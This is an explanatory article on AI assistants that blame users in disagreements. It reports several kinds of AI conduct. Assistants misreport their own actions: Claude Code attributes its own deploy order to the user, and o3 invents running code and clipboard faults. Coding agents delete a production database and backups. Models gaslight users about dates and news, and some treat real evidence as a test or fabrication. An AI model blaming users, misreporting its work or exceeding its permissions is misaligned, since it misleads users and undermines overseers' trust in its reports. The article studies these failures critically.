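# AI assistants that blame users in disagreements, and what this does to trust

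## What counts as an assistant blaming a user?

An AI assistant is a program built on a language model that answers questions and carries out tasks in conversation. Users sometimes object to its answers, whether those answers are wrong or right. An assistant and a user are in a dispute when they have made incompatible claims and at least one of them has objected. A dispute can go badly in several ways. The assistant may drop a correct answer because the user pushed back, which is a form of what researchers call sycophancy. It may keep a false claim after a valid correction, which is wrong persistence. Or it may tell the user that the mistake is theirs, as Microsoft's Bing chatbot did in 2023 in an argument about what year it was.

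Few experiments have directly studied language models that blame their users. Most of the concepts for describing this behaviour come from psychological research on how people explain failures and criticise one another, and some come from experiments on robots and virtual agents.

Take an invented case. A user uploads a contract and asks how much notice either side must give to end it. The assistant answers that the contract has no termination clause, and the user objects that the clause is on page nine. The assistant might now do any of the following:

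- contradict the user: "The file has eight pages, and none of them contains a termination clause."
- name the user's error as the cause: "You uploaded an earlier draft, which is why the clause is missing."
- criticise the user: "You should have checked which draft you were sending before you told me I was wrong."
- say that it is neutral: "I have no stake in this contract, so you can rely on my reading."

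A contradiction is a claim about the document, and anyone can settle it by opening the file. A fault attribution is a statement about who or what caused an error. "You uploaded an earlier draft" assumes that the assistant read the file correctly and adds an explanation for the missing clause, so it needs more evidence than the contradiction did. Blame is a fault attribution that also criticises the one held responsible, so it also needs some reason to think that the user ought to have done better. A neutrality claim is a statement by the assistant that it has no bias, stake or opinion, offered as a reason to believe it. Such a claim doesn't show that the assistant read page nine correctly, because an unbiased reader can still miss a page.

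In everyday English, "to blame" covers both fault and blame, which makes the difference easy to miss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a hurricane that is to blame for destroying a harbour, meaning only that the hurricane caused the damage. Philosophers distinguish this causal sense from blame between people, which is what we give up when we forgive. Someone who forgives a colleague for sending the wrong draft still thinks the colleague sent it, but no longer holds it against them.

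Researchers who count blame also have to draw these lines, and they differ on where. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) classifies replies to users who describe a conflict with another person, not with the assistant. It counts as blame any suggestion that the user acted wrongly, including advice to stop and half-excuses such as "you're not entirely at fault, but". This rule is broad. In the contract example, it would probably count "next time, send the final draft", which many users would take as a tip.

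In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to the ages and genders of the writers, then disclosed the true labels and asked each model to explain its choices. A search for set word patterns found language that blamed the text or the setup for the error in only 4 of 603 explanations. This does not measure how often models blame users, because the patterns looked for excuses about the text and the setup. They also picked up statements that the model stood by its reasoning, which is persistence and blames nobody. The 603 sessions also include many in which the model had matched all three answers correctly and had no error to explain.

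### What an assistant can know about a user's mistake

An assistant can blame a user for four kinds of fault, which differ in how much of the evidence the assistant can access.

| Fault | Example | What the assistant could check |
|---|---|---|
| Memory or perception | "You are thinking of a different contract." | Earlier messages, if it still has them; nothing that the user read elsewhere |
| Input or instruction | "You sent the wrong draft." | The file it received and the typed request |
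| Device | "Your upload cut off the last page." | An error message the user pastes in, or the machine itself if the assistant can run commands on it |
| Motive | "You are trying to catch me out." | Only what the user has written about their aims |

An assistant can best support claims about the user's input, because it can quote the request or file back to the user. But it sees only the text that the upload software extracted from a file. If the software dropped page nine, the result would look the same to the assistant as an earlier draft with eight pages. The assistant can therefore say "The text I received ends at page eight," but "You sent the wrong draft" would be a guess unless something in the file marked it as a draft.

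A false accusation of misremembering is especially hard for a user to rebut, because they would have to rely on the memory in doubt. *A LINDDUN-based Privacy Threat Modeling Framework for GenAI* includes a hypothetical example.

In a hypothetical case from that 2026 framework, an HR chatbot tells an employee that their holiday is approved and later denies having said so. A log of the first conversation would settle the dispute, but a chatbot that can't access the log has no grounds for the denial. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a safety test for AI counsellors, calls the same kind of harm "gaslighting", which it defines as leading users to distrust their own memory, feelings or judgement. Neither the hypothetical case nor the definition is evidence of how often this happens.

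An assistant has the least evidence when it accuses a user of bad motives. An objection is not evidence of bad faith, because honest users also object when they are right.

None of this makes it wrong to tell users that they have made a mistake, since people do sometimes send the wrong draft. *I think you are doing a bad job!* (van der Hoorn, Neerincx and de Graaf, 2021) describes an experiment that separated whom a machine blames from whether the blame is correct. Sixty people each played a counting game with a humanoid robot, and every team came sixth. The robot then told some players, "I think you are doing a bad job." On-screen scores showed half of those players that they had done worse than the robot, which made the remark fair, and showed the other half that they had done better, which made it unfair.

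In that game, both parties could see the evidence on the screen. In most disputes with an assistant they can't, so an accusation can be true by luck. An assistant that says "you sent the wrong draft" without evidence is wrong to blame the user even if the user did send the wrong draft, because it would have said the same thing to a user who had sent the right one.

### How people explain failures

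Attribution theory, the branch of psychology that studies how people decide what caused an event, goes back to the Austrian psychologist Fritz Heider, who published *The Psychology of Interpersonal Relations* in 1958. Later textbooks took from Heider mainly a distinction between causes in the person and causes in the situation. Malle and Ickes (2000), in *Fritz Heider*, argue that this reading misses the theory's central distinction, between intentional and unintentional behaviour. Heider also distinguished explaining why someone failed from explaining why someone did something. For example, "You sent an earlier draft" explains a failure, while "You are trying to catch me out" attributes a motive, and evidence for one of these explanations is not evidence for the other.

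In 1967 Harold Kelley proposed that people use three cues about how an effect varies to infer its cause. In the contract case, the effect to explain is that the assistant found no clause in this file.

Consensus is whether other people get the same result, such as a colleague who opens the file and also finds no clause. Distinctiveness is whether the result is peculiar to this file or the assistant overlooks clauses in other contracts too. Consistency is whether the result repeats on a second and third attempt. If the colleague also finds nothing, the assistant does well on other contracts and the result repeats, the cause is probably in the file. If the colleague sees the clause right away and the assistant often misses such clauses, the cause is probably in the assistant. A result that changes between attempts suggests a temporary cause, such as a failed upload.

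Within a single conversation the assistant usually has none of these three cues, because it has only one file, one attempt and no other reader. The user can collect all three in a few minutes, which is a reason for the assistant to suggest the checks before it assigns blame.

Bernard Weiner asked what follows once people have settled on a cause. Weiner (2018) describes causes by their locus (inside or outside the person), their stability (lasting or temporary) and their controllability. If a user sends the wrong draft, haste is an internal, temporary and controllable cause, while a poor memory is internal, lasting and uncontrollable. Failure from a controllable cause, such as lack of effort, draws anger and blame from onlookers, while failure from an uncontrollable one, such as lack of aptitude, draws sympathy. People also expect a lasting cause to produce the same result again. So an assistant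 that says "you never read these things properly", rather than "you misread page nine", discounts the user's next objection in advance.

Whether an error was controllable also depends on whose control is meant. A user can't control whether a converter drops pages, but the company that runs it can. Users seem to make such distinctions unprompted. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, participants distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company when considering who was responsible for an error.

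Self-serving bias is the tendency to credit oneself for success and to blame others or circumstances for failure. It also affects users in a dispute, since people tend to credit themselves when their work with a computer succeeds and blame the computer when it fails. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) adapts a classic test for this bias to language models. The researchers tell the model that it has either failed or completed a task, then ask it to rate on a seven-point scale how far internal factors explain the result. A gap between the ratings for failure and success indicates the bias.

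A model's text can show a similar pattern without being self-serving. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) reports that language models tend to attribute success to effort or ability and failure to outside causes, but the models were explaining other people's results, so they had no failure of their own to excuse.

### Blame needs grounds

Attribution theory covers the step from an error to its cause. Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe give the fullest account of the further step to criticism in *A Theory of Blame* (2014). They treat blame as a judgement about a person, distinct from the judgement that an event was bad or that an act was wrong. They also hold that blame requires warrant, meaning that whoever blames must be able to give grounds. People can call an act "just wrong" without explaining why, but they don't accept "He deserves blame, but I can't tell you why."

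The grounds follow a set order, called a path in the theory. Someone first notices that an event has violated a norm, in this case that the wrong contract arrived. They then ask whether a person caused it and, if the user did, whether it was on purpose. If the act was deliberate, the amount of blame depends on the user's reasons, and good reasons remove most of it. For example, a user might send an old draft to try the assistant out before trusting it with the real one. If it was an accident, blame requires that the user had both an obligation to prevent it and the capacity to do so.

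In the contract case, the assistant might find "draft 2" in a header, which is decent evidence that the user sent an early version. But it can't tell from the header whether both drafts had the same file name, or whether a colleague supplied the file and the user couldn't have known it was an early version. The assistant could therefore have grounds for attributing the fault to the user without having any for blaming them.

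Blame is not warranted if the reasons given for it are false. *It's (Not) Your Fault! Blame and Trust Repair in Human-Agent Cooperation*, by Buchholz, Kulms and Kopp, describes a study in which people played a block-placing puzzle with an on-screen character called Sam. In one version, Sam looked angry at the end and said, "Now it is your fault that we lost!", adding that they would have played better together if the participant had placed the blocks differently. This had the form of warranted blame, since it pointed to something the participant could have done, but the researchers had set the target so that everyone failed. Sam also always moved first and took the same type of block, which made the lines harder to fill, so any grounds for complaint were the participant's.

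On this theory, a creature without norms cannot blame anyone, and it is debatable whether a language model has norms in the required sense. But Malle and colleagues distinguish the private judgement from its public expression, and only the expression reaches the user. The demand for grounds applies to a sentence that criticises someone, whether or not a private judgement lies behind it.

People enforce that demand on each other to some extent. An article in In-Mind argues that people tend to reject unwarranted blame and may blame the critic for it. But according to *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, standards of evidence decline when the critic has high status or is anonymous, and when the exchange happens online. If this finding about human critics also applies to assistants, conversations with assistants do little to discourage unwarranted blame, because they take place online and usually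 without a third person who could check the charge.

### Trust, credibility and calibration

Whether users believe an accusation and how it affects their later dealings with the assistant are questions about trust. Lee and See's *Trust in automation* gives the usual definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help someone reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Van der Hoorn and colleagues recount that research on robots divides trust into two kinds. Performance trust is the belief that a system will do its task reliably, and social trust is the belief that it is honest and well-intentioned. The user with the contract could lose only performance trust by deciding that the assistant reads badly but means well, or only social trust by deciding that it reads well but won't admit a mistake.

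Source credibility is how believable a source seems, and people judge it mainly by expertise and trustworthiness. Buchholz and colleagues measured both in Sam, using ratings such as "knowledgeable" and "capable" for expertise. A claim of neutrality appeals only to trustworthiness, so it gives the user no reason to think the assistant is good at reading contracts.

The aim is appropriate reliance, which means following the assistant when it is right and one's own judgement when it is wrong, so more trust is not always better. This would be easier if the assistant's confidence were a good guide to its accuracy. Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right, and Lee measured it by subtracting accuracy from average stated confidence. When the models saw the three exam answers without any context, DeepSeek V4 was 88% confident and 23% correct, while Claude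 Fable 5 was underconfident, at 67% confident and 94% correct. GPT-5.6 Sol's confidence almost matched its accuracy, at 64% and 63%. Yet across the matching tasks, its confidence showed no detectable link to whether a particular answer was right, which is what a user needs to judge in a dispute.

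## What have assistants said to users who corrected them?

The best-known cases date from February 2023 to September 2026 and come from transcripts, screenshots, forum posts and press reports. This makes them evidence about real language models, but nearly all are single conversations, not experiments.

| Case | Claim in dispute | User's evidence | Where the assistant put the fault | How it ended |
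|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing, February 2023 | The year is 2022 | The date on a phone | The phone, then the user's character and motives | Bing demanded an apology |
| Gemini 2.5, April 2025 | The year is 2024 | File dates and the user's word | The user's clock or typing | No concession on the year |
| Gemini 3, November 2025 | The year is 2024 | Articles, images, screenshots | Trickery by the user | Apology after a web search |
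| ChatGPT, April 2026 | US forces did not capture Nicolás Maduro | News reports and a presidential speech | Forged documents | Grudging, partial concession |
| ChatGPT Voice, September 2026 | "Seventeen" has three e's | The assistant's own spelling | Nobody | No concession |
| Claude Code, January 2026 | The user ordered a draft's publication | The user's word | The user | Repair without a retraction |

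### Bing and the year 2022

Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023. Within days, a Reddit user called Curious_Evolver asked it where *Avatar: The Way of Water* was showing. The film had opened two months earlier, but Bing replied that it wasn't out yet and gave a release date of 16 December 2022. It also correctly gave the current date as 12 February 2023. *Bing* (Willison, 2023) reproduces much of the conversation that followed.

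The user pointed out that 2022 can't be in the future if the year is 2023. Bing accepted the logic, but then apologised for having said the year was 2023, which was correct, and said it was 2022.

The user then checked their phone, which showed 2023. Bing answered that the phone might have the wrong settings, or "a virus or a bug that is messing with the date". These were guesses, since Bing couldn't inspect the phone, but it then stated as fact that the phone was wrong. It mainly appealed to its own authority to support the year 2022, saying "Please trust me, I'm Bing, and I know the date." When the user suggested that Bing was wrong because it was new, it replied that it had been around since 2009. That was true of the search engine, but the chatbot was about a week old. Bing also offered to show evidence for 2022, but produced none in the exchange that Willison reproduces.

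After that, Bing mostly criticised the user, calling them unreasonable and stubborn, then wrong, confused and rude. At one point the user, probably by a slip, offered to give reasons why it was 2022, which was Bing's own position. Bing refused this too, saying the user had given it no reason to trust them. When the user said they had meant well, Bing accused them of trying to deceive it. It ended by giving the user three options: admit the error and apologise, change the subject, or start a new conversation "with a better attitude". The screen showed buttons for the first two.

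Willison concluded that the screenshots probably weren't fake, because they resembled other strange Bing conversations and the poster's history looked like an ordinary Reddit user's. Microsoft didn't dispute them in its statement to Fortune. Pringle (2023), in *Microsoft’s ChatGPT-powered Bing is getting ‘unhinged’ and argumentative, some users say*, reports that a spokesperson saw the replies and said the company expected mistakes during the preview. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft restricts interactions with Bing bot after users receive strange responses* (2023), Microsoft capped chats at five messages per session and 50 per day on 18 February, because the odd replies came mainly in long sessions. The cap could shorten arguments, but it couldn't correct Bing's error about the date.

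### Gemini and the year 2024

Two years later, Google's Gemini 2.5 made the same kind of mistake much more politely. The user who started *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, was working on a script that output dates from 2025. In its reasoning, the text that some models write before they reply, Gemini described those dates as far in the future and "likely just a system clock issue on the user's machine".

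The user asked what day Gemini thought it was. Gemini apologised profusely, but for the wrong thing. It said April 2025 was only about a year away, so "far" had been an exaggeration. The user then told it directly that today was 3 April 2025.

The reasoning that followed listed four explanations for this message: the user had made a typo (marked as most likely), really believed that it was 2025, was testing the model, or had a machine with a wrongly set clock. It omitted the possibility that Gemini's own information was a year old. The reasoning also included a plan to raise the matter without sounding accusatory, and the reply was friendly. It began with "That's quite a time jump!", then suggested "a mix-up" and cited Gemini's "internal system clock". Another forum member objected that language models have no such clock and get the date only from a person or a tool.

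The reply alone reads as a mild suggestion and doesn't show that the assistant had ranked a typo by the user first. Mild suggestions can still waste time. One member of the forum described troubleshooting Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts on a network, while the assistant kept insisting that the environment had the wrong date. A user told this may go looking for a clock fault that doesn't exist.

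Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, tried Gemini 3 in November 2025, a day before its release. According to Storyboard18's *Google’s Gemini 3 fell into ‘temporal shock’* (2025), the model insisted that the year was 2024 and accused Karpathy of trying to trick it. When he showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google searches, it called them fabrications and pointed out supposed signs of AI manipulation.

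Karpathy had forgotten to switch on the model's search tool. Once it was on, Gemini 3 looked up the headlines, confirmed the date and apologised for doubting the evidence. It wrote, "I am suffering from a massive case of temporal shock right now," according to TechCrunch's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued*.

Gemini 3 claimed to have found signs of forgery in material that was genuine, so what it found can't have been signs of forgery. It would have been right to reply that it couldn't verify the articles. An assistant has some reason to trust a search over a screenshot, since a user can fake a screenshot more easily than the web.

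Other users have had experiences similar to Karpathy's. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* reports that the model was asked to edit part of its author's newsletter on recent events in AI, and that its summarised reasoning described the text as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". The author hadn't asked about the date and found the remark only by reading the reasoning, so there was no dispute. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a 2026 forum post, describes how Gemini, working as a coding agent, added dead reference links to a website. Gemini then explained that it had thought 2026 was in the future.

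### Denying the news

A model that is wrong about the year will also be wrong about what has happened since its training data ended. On 3 January 2026 US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. That morning WIRED magazine asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and the AI search service Perplexity, the same question about the capture.

ChatGPT denied that the US had invaded Venezuela and captured Nicolás Maduro, replying, "That didn't happen." Marcus's *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news* quotes its suggestions for where the user's "confusion" might have come from, which included sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity's answer, reproduced in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, also attributed such claims to "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Claude had no record of the event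 either, but WIRED's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees* reports that Claude gave its training cutoff as January 2025, searched for current news and then summarised the morning's events with ten sources. Gemini also got the news right, according to Marcus.

Those were answers to a single question. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, a post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces nearly all of a much longer argument with ChatGPT. The argument took place in April, more than three months after the capture.

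The disagreement began when ChatGPT said that Maduro was still in power. The blogger listed eight sources for his capture, including CNN, Al Jazeera and the Congressional Research Service. ChatGPT suggested that the list came from faulty search results or spoofed pages, and asked for the text of an actual article. The blogger pasted in a BBC report. ChatGPT called it "a fabricated or corrupted article", citing missing spaces in the byline and the stray word "ADVERTISEMENT". Copying text from a web page usually produces both.

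The blogger then supplied an Associated Press report. In the same reply, ChatGPT said the report contradicted itself and was "almost too coherent". It asked for something harder to fake. The blogger supplied a passage about the raid from the president's State of the Union address, and ChatGPT dismissed it as an imitation of the president's style. When the blogger pasted the whole speech, ChatGPT answered that so many momentous events in one document could not all be real.

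It was reasonable to ask for evidence of such a dramatic claim, but by this stage ChatGPT's requests no longer tested anything, because it could reject a report either for contradicting itself or for being coherent. Its replies were kinder to the blogger than Bing's had been to Curious_Evolver. It wrote, "This isn't you being careless," and said the fault lay with whoever had forged the documents. But it still treated the blogger as the person the forgers had fooled, and added a short lecture on how users fall for professional formatting.

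After the blogger brought up headlines about an American soldier who had bet on the raid, ChatGPT finally agreed, "in a limited, qualified sense", that Maduro was in US custody. It based this on "the material in this conversation", much of which it had earlier called fake.

The same transcript contains a second denial, about the mayor of New York. Zohran Mamdani had taken office on 1 January 2026, but ChatGPT maintained that Eric Adams was still mayor. The blogger replied with a Times of Israel post by Abe Gurko, who had lost patience with ChatGPT over the same point. In Gurko's account, which is mostly paraphrase, ChatGPT said that he was confused and should check the sources, and conceded only reluctantly. When Gurko showed it his finished essay about the quarrel, it again denied that Mamdani was mayor and warned that the essay was unpublishable. Gurko printed that reply as an end note.

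ChatGPT then misread the end note in its conversation with the blogger. It took its own mistaken earlier reply for Claude's and cited it as a sign that another assistant agreed about Mamdani. On 22 May the blogger asked once more, and ChatGPT wrote that it needed to correct its earlier answers. One message later it called this an overcorrection. It admitted that it had been too certain, but it never said outright that Mamdani was the mayor.

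### Three e's in "seventeen"

All these disputes concerned facts outside the conversation, so the assistant could have doubted the user's evidence. In September 2026 a content creator known as Husk posted a video of a dispute where it had no such reason for doubt. Husk asked ChatGPT's Voice mode how many e's there are in "seventeen", and it said three instead of four. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, reports that about five times it spelled the word correctly, letter by letter, and counted three again. When it finally said "Alright", Husk asked whether that meant it agreed, and it answered, "No, it's still three."

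Landymore calls this gaslighting, but in the exchange as reported, ChatGPT persists in its error without ever saying that Husk misheard, miscounted or meant harm. Husk could settle the matter by counting, and the evidence came from what ChatGPT itself had said.

ChatGPT had also told Husk that it ran on GPT-6, "pretty much" the smartest model available. An OpenAI employee replied to the video that Voice runs on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question to a more capable model but had not done so here. This matches OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live*, which describes a voice model that keeps the conversation going while reasoning and complex tasks run in the background. Husk asked why a user's objection wouldn't trigger the handover, and the employee called this a "good point". Husk had asked GPT-Live-1 about the same word in July, just after its release, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just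 Can’t Beat This TikToker* reports that it answered two.

### Coding agents and orders that nobody gave

Coding agents run commands and change files on a user's computer. When one does damage, the dispute is often about who told it to.

In *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, Gareth Dwyer (2026) describes asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in January 2026 for the five worst typos in a draft article. Claude Code found five, then produced a message saying that the typos were intentional and ending "Please deploy". It mistook this for an instruction from Dwyer and published the draft. When Dwyer asked whether it had really just done that, it answered, "Ha, no that was your message!" It then fixed the typos and published again.

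The tone was cheerful and the damage small, but the assistant plainly attributed its own action to the user. A follow-up post, *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026), describes a more alarming case from Reddit, in which Claude wrote "Tear down the H100 too", referring to an Nvidia AI chip, and then maintained that the user had given the order. Dwyer first suspected the software around the model that labels each message with its sender. After readers reported similar mix-ups in other products, it was unclear whether the software or the model was at fault.

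Users can normally win such a dispute by scrolling up, but that may not work if the log is wrong. In May 2026 a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, found messages in the transcript that they had never sent, including one that chose option B from a list the agent had offered. The agent acted on them. In the forum thread *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* (2026), Cursor's staff confirmed two known bugs. The software sometimes prompted the agent to continue after it had already finished, and the model sometimes reproduced the hidden labels that mark a message as the user's. The agent didn't accuse anyone, but a third party reading the transcript could easily have sided with it. The user received about $30 in compensation but stopped using Cursor, citing lost trust.

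An agent that has invented a user's message can admit the mistake when corrected. In a discussion that Young started on the forum LessWrong, one commenter describes Claude Code asking whether to save some changes and then answering yes on the user's behalf. The commenter interrupted to say they hadn't typed that. Claude Code immediately agreed that the message wasn't theirs and said it would disregard it. This happened in late March 2026, two months after Dwyer got a flat denial from the same product.

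There is less evidence that agents delete files and then blame the user. In *CRITICAL: Cursor application self-deletes for the second time*, a user reports that the agent emptied a project folder and then asked why the user had done it. The user posted no transcript, and a staff member had to ask for the prompt and the command. Another forum member blamed the user for working without backups.

In two other deletion cases, the model named the agent's own action as the cause. After someone lost most of the files on a Mac, Claude explained that Claude Code had accidentally included the home directory in a deletion command (Willison, 2025). In April 2026, a company founder reported that a Cursor agent had deleted the firm's production database and its backups in nine seconds. When the founder asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken (lifeof_jer, *An AI Agent Just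 Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*).

### Why the users in these stories are nearly always right

In the disputes over dates and news, the assistants met each new piece of evidence from the user with a new reason to distrust it, such as a virus, a typo or a forgery. They gave little weight to the simpler explanation that their own information was old. These disputes alone don't show that assistants generally behave like this when users correct them.

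These cases can't show how often assistants blame users, how often they are right to, or how the companies compare, because people post a conversation when the assistant has been absurdly or infuriatingly wrong. Hardly anyone posts a chat in which the assistant suggested that a phone's clock was off and was right, or one in which it said "you're right, sorry" and the conversation continued. Some of the users were also trying to provoke mistakes. Husk often tests voice models in public, and had already caught this one in a mistake about the same word.

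WIRED's test comes closest to a fair sample because the magazine asked four products the same question and reported both the failures and the successes. Two of the four denied the news. However, the test used only one question, asked within hours of the event.

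## Why do assistants blame users, and how often does it happen?

In most of the public cases, the assistant stuck to a false claim and also found fault with the user, their device or their evidence. Researchers have run many experiments on why language models stick to false claims but hardly any on why they blame users, so most of the proposed causes are better supported as explanations for persistence than for blame.

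### Beliefs frozen at the training cutoff

A language model learns facts from text that ends at its training cutoff. Unless its software supplies today's date or a search tool, the model can only guess the year, and it tends to pick one that its training data covers well. If a user says it is 2026, that contradicts almost everything in the training data. The model will treat a typing error, a joke or a wrong clock as more likely than the truth, and each of these explanations puts the fault on the user's side.

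The cutoff explains why so many of the disputes concerned dates and recent news, but it can't explain the blame by itself. Claude had the same gap in its knowledge when WIRED asked about Nicolás Maduro, and it stated its cutoff and ran a search. A cutoff also can't explain a dispute about the letters in "seventeen".

### Consistency with the assistant's own earlier answers

Before each reply, a model rereads the conversation, including what it has already written, so its earlier answer can serve as evidence that the answer is right. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested this with questions about the latitude of cities. A model chose between two latitudes and then received advice, which the researchers had set themselves but presented as coming from a second language model with a stated accuracy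 of 50% to 100%. In half of the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers had replaced it with "xx".

The main model, Google's Gemma 3 12B, changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when its first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. When the advice contradicted the first answer, making that answer visible cut the rate from 85.0% to 39.2%. The effect disappeared when the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model, so Gemma was sticking to its own answer rather than to any visible answer.

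But in an easier task, the model had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers swapped its answer for a wrong one. It abandoned the wrong answer about three-quarters of the time, so it wasn't simply copying.

The same experiments also showed the opposite fault, with the model losing too much confidence when an adviser disagreed. Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time picks the other one. By Bayes' rule, the model's confidence should fall to 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, its confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as it should have. In this example, its confidence would fall to about 37%, and it would switch to the adviser's answer.

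In a real conversation the assistant can nearly always see its earlier answer, so both tendencies act at once. They roughly cancelled out in the trials that combined a visible answer with contrary advice, though Gemma ended up slightly too confident. GPT-4o and o1-preview also favoured answers they could see. Kumaran and colleagues published this work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, but the models date from 2024 and 2025, and the advice was presented as coming from a machine, not an annoyed user. In related work, Kumaran (2026) concluded in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* that the confidence models report reflects how committed they are to an answer more than whether it is right.

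Overconfidence may be only part of the explanation. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models resist outside feedback even when researchers account for how confident they are, how familiar the material is and how complex the reasoning is. The paper gives no definite explanation for the remaining resistance.

A model's earlier text can also mislead it about events. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a project in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals such as reducing global poverty. When the charity Heifer International turned down a tool the agents had built, Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it. The claim grew over dozens of emails. Claude Opus 4.1 had both the rejection and the supposed validation in its notes, but still told outsiders that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. An agent with notes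 like these could sincerely tell a user that they were misremembering.

### Invented explanations

Users who catch a mistake often ask how it happened. The assistant usually can't find out, because it has no reliable access to the process that produced its answer. But it can always make up a plausible explanation, and in doing so it can blame anyone, including the user.

The research lab Transluce studied such explanations in April 2025, using over 1,000 conversations that human testers and automated agents had with a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3 model. The model had no tool for running code in these tests, but it often said that it had run code. In 71 transcripts it claimed to have used its own laptop, and Transluce counted 352 invented justifications for code the model had supposedly run.

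In the best-known transcript, a user asked o3 for a random prime number. o3 gave a number and said it had checked it with a program. When the user pointed out that the number was divisible by 3, o3 said it had mistyped it, and that it had found a real prime but lost it because of a clipboard fault. o3 had no keyboard or clipboard, and it had not run a program.

o3 therefore blamed its own imaginary typing and an imaginary device, and left the user out of it. The transcript is strong evidence that a model will invent the cause of an error, but not that it will choose the user as the cause. Still, a model that can make up its own typing slip can make up the user's just as easily.

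Transluce suggested that some of this happens because the software discards the reasoning o3 writes out before it replies. By the next turn, o3 can't look up how it reached its answer, so it has to produce a plausible account.

Readers of the study disagreed about what o3 was doing. Some saw self-serving deception. They thought training had rewarded o3 for appearing to complete tasks, so it claimed to have done the work and defended the claim when a user challenged it. Others saw improvised role-play. On their view, a chat model continues a transcript in which a character called the assistant speaks, and it fills the gaps with what a person in that position might say, such as that they made a typing slip while copying out a long number.

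Role-play better explains some of o3's other false claims, such as telling users that it spent a weekend reading a document, which nobody would believe and which gained it nothing. Deception better explains the claim to have run code, since a user might believe it and think better of the answer. Both explanations could be true of the same model, but they predict different patterns of blame. A deceptive model should blame the user when that protects its answer, while a role-playing model should blame whoever a person would blame in that situation, which may well be the model itself.

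AI Village ran 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours and found no case where a model stated in its reasoning that it intended to lie and then lied, but it did record many convenient falsehoods. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro blamed bugs in the interface when it had failed to press buttons correctly. A model that made the same false claim in an ordinary chat would often be blaming the user's device.

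An assistant that accepts blame may understand its error no better than one that blames the user, because invented explanations can also be humble. After Brianne Lee revealed who had really written the three exam answers, DeepSeek V4 opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user. It used a form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of them, and in the passages that Lee read, it was criticising its own reasoning. It was also the least accurate and most confident of the six models when it saw the answers without any context.

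### Suspicion learned in training

Developers train assistants to resist manipulation such as prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in web pages and documents for the model to follow. Developers also train and test models in made-up scenarios. Either practice could teach a model that surprising text is probably fake, and it might then treat a user's genuine screenshot as a trick.

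Gemini's reasoning gives this idea some support. In February 2026 a user asked Gemini 3 who led the US Department of War. It answered correctly, but in its reasoning it had treated the news results as "alternate reality or satire". On another question from the same user, it treated the current date in its prompt as further evidence that someone was testing it. Supplying the date is the obvious way to make up for an old training cutoff, but here it made Gemini more suspicious. This reasoning can't show where the suspicion came from, though, and the link to training against prompt injection is only a guess by users.

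In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) measured a milder distrust of users in four small open models. They showed each model evidence for the right answer to questions it had answered wrongly. When they presented the evidence as a reference note, the models corrected between 54% and 64% of their wrong answers, averaged over four sets of questions. When the same text began with "I think", as if it were the user's own claim, the models corrected between 40% and 56%. It is reasonable to trust a reference more than a user's word, but this caution made the models less likely to correct their mistakes when the user was right.

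### Training against sycophancy that overshoots

A developer can reduce sycophancy by training a model to keep its answer when users disagree. But if the users in the training examples are always wrong, the model may learn that users in general are wrong.

In *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in three small models of about seven billion parameters each. They collected 1,000 cases in which a model had answered wrongly, then had a user suggest the right answer and add "I am not sure". Models fine-tuned to disagree with users' false claims accepted only 27.4% to 46.7% of these valid corrections. Models without that training that were told to think step by step accepted 60.9% to 75.2%, but partly because they accepted most suggestions, since the instruction gave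 almost no protection against sycophancy.

Ma and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained Llama 3.1 8B on a fact-checking dataset to keep its correct answers under pressure. The model gave in 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also accepted evidence from a reference note 53.7 points less often. The trade-off didn't appear on questions about obscure people and works, where the same kind of training made the model give in 41.9 points less often and accept evidence 9.6 points more often.

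Changing a model's internal activity directly can have the same side effect. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) describes a method meant to suppress flattery that also cut the model's agreement with correct factual statements by 30% under neutrally worded prompts.

This is good evidence that training against sycophancy can make models, at least small ones, stick to wrong answers. But the published results are only counts of answers, so they don't show whether the models that did this also blamed users for the mistake.

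### Imitation of human arguments

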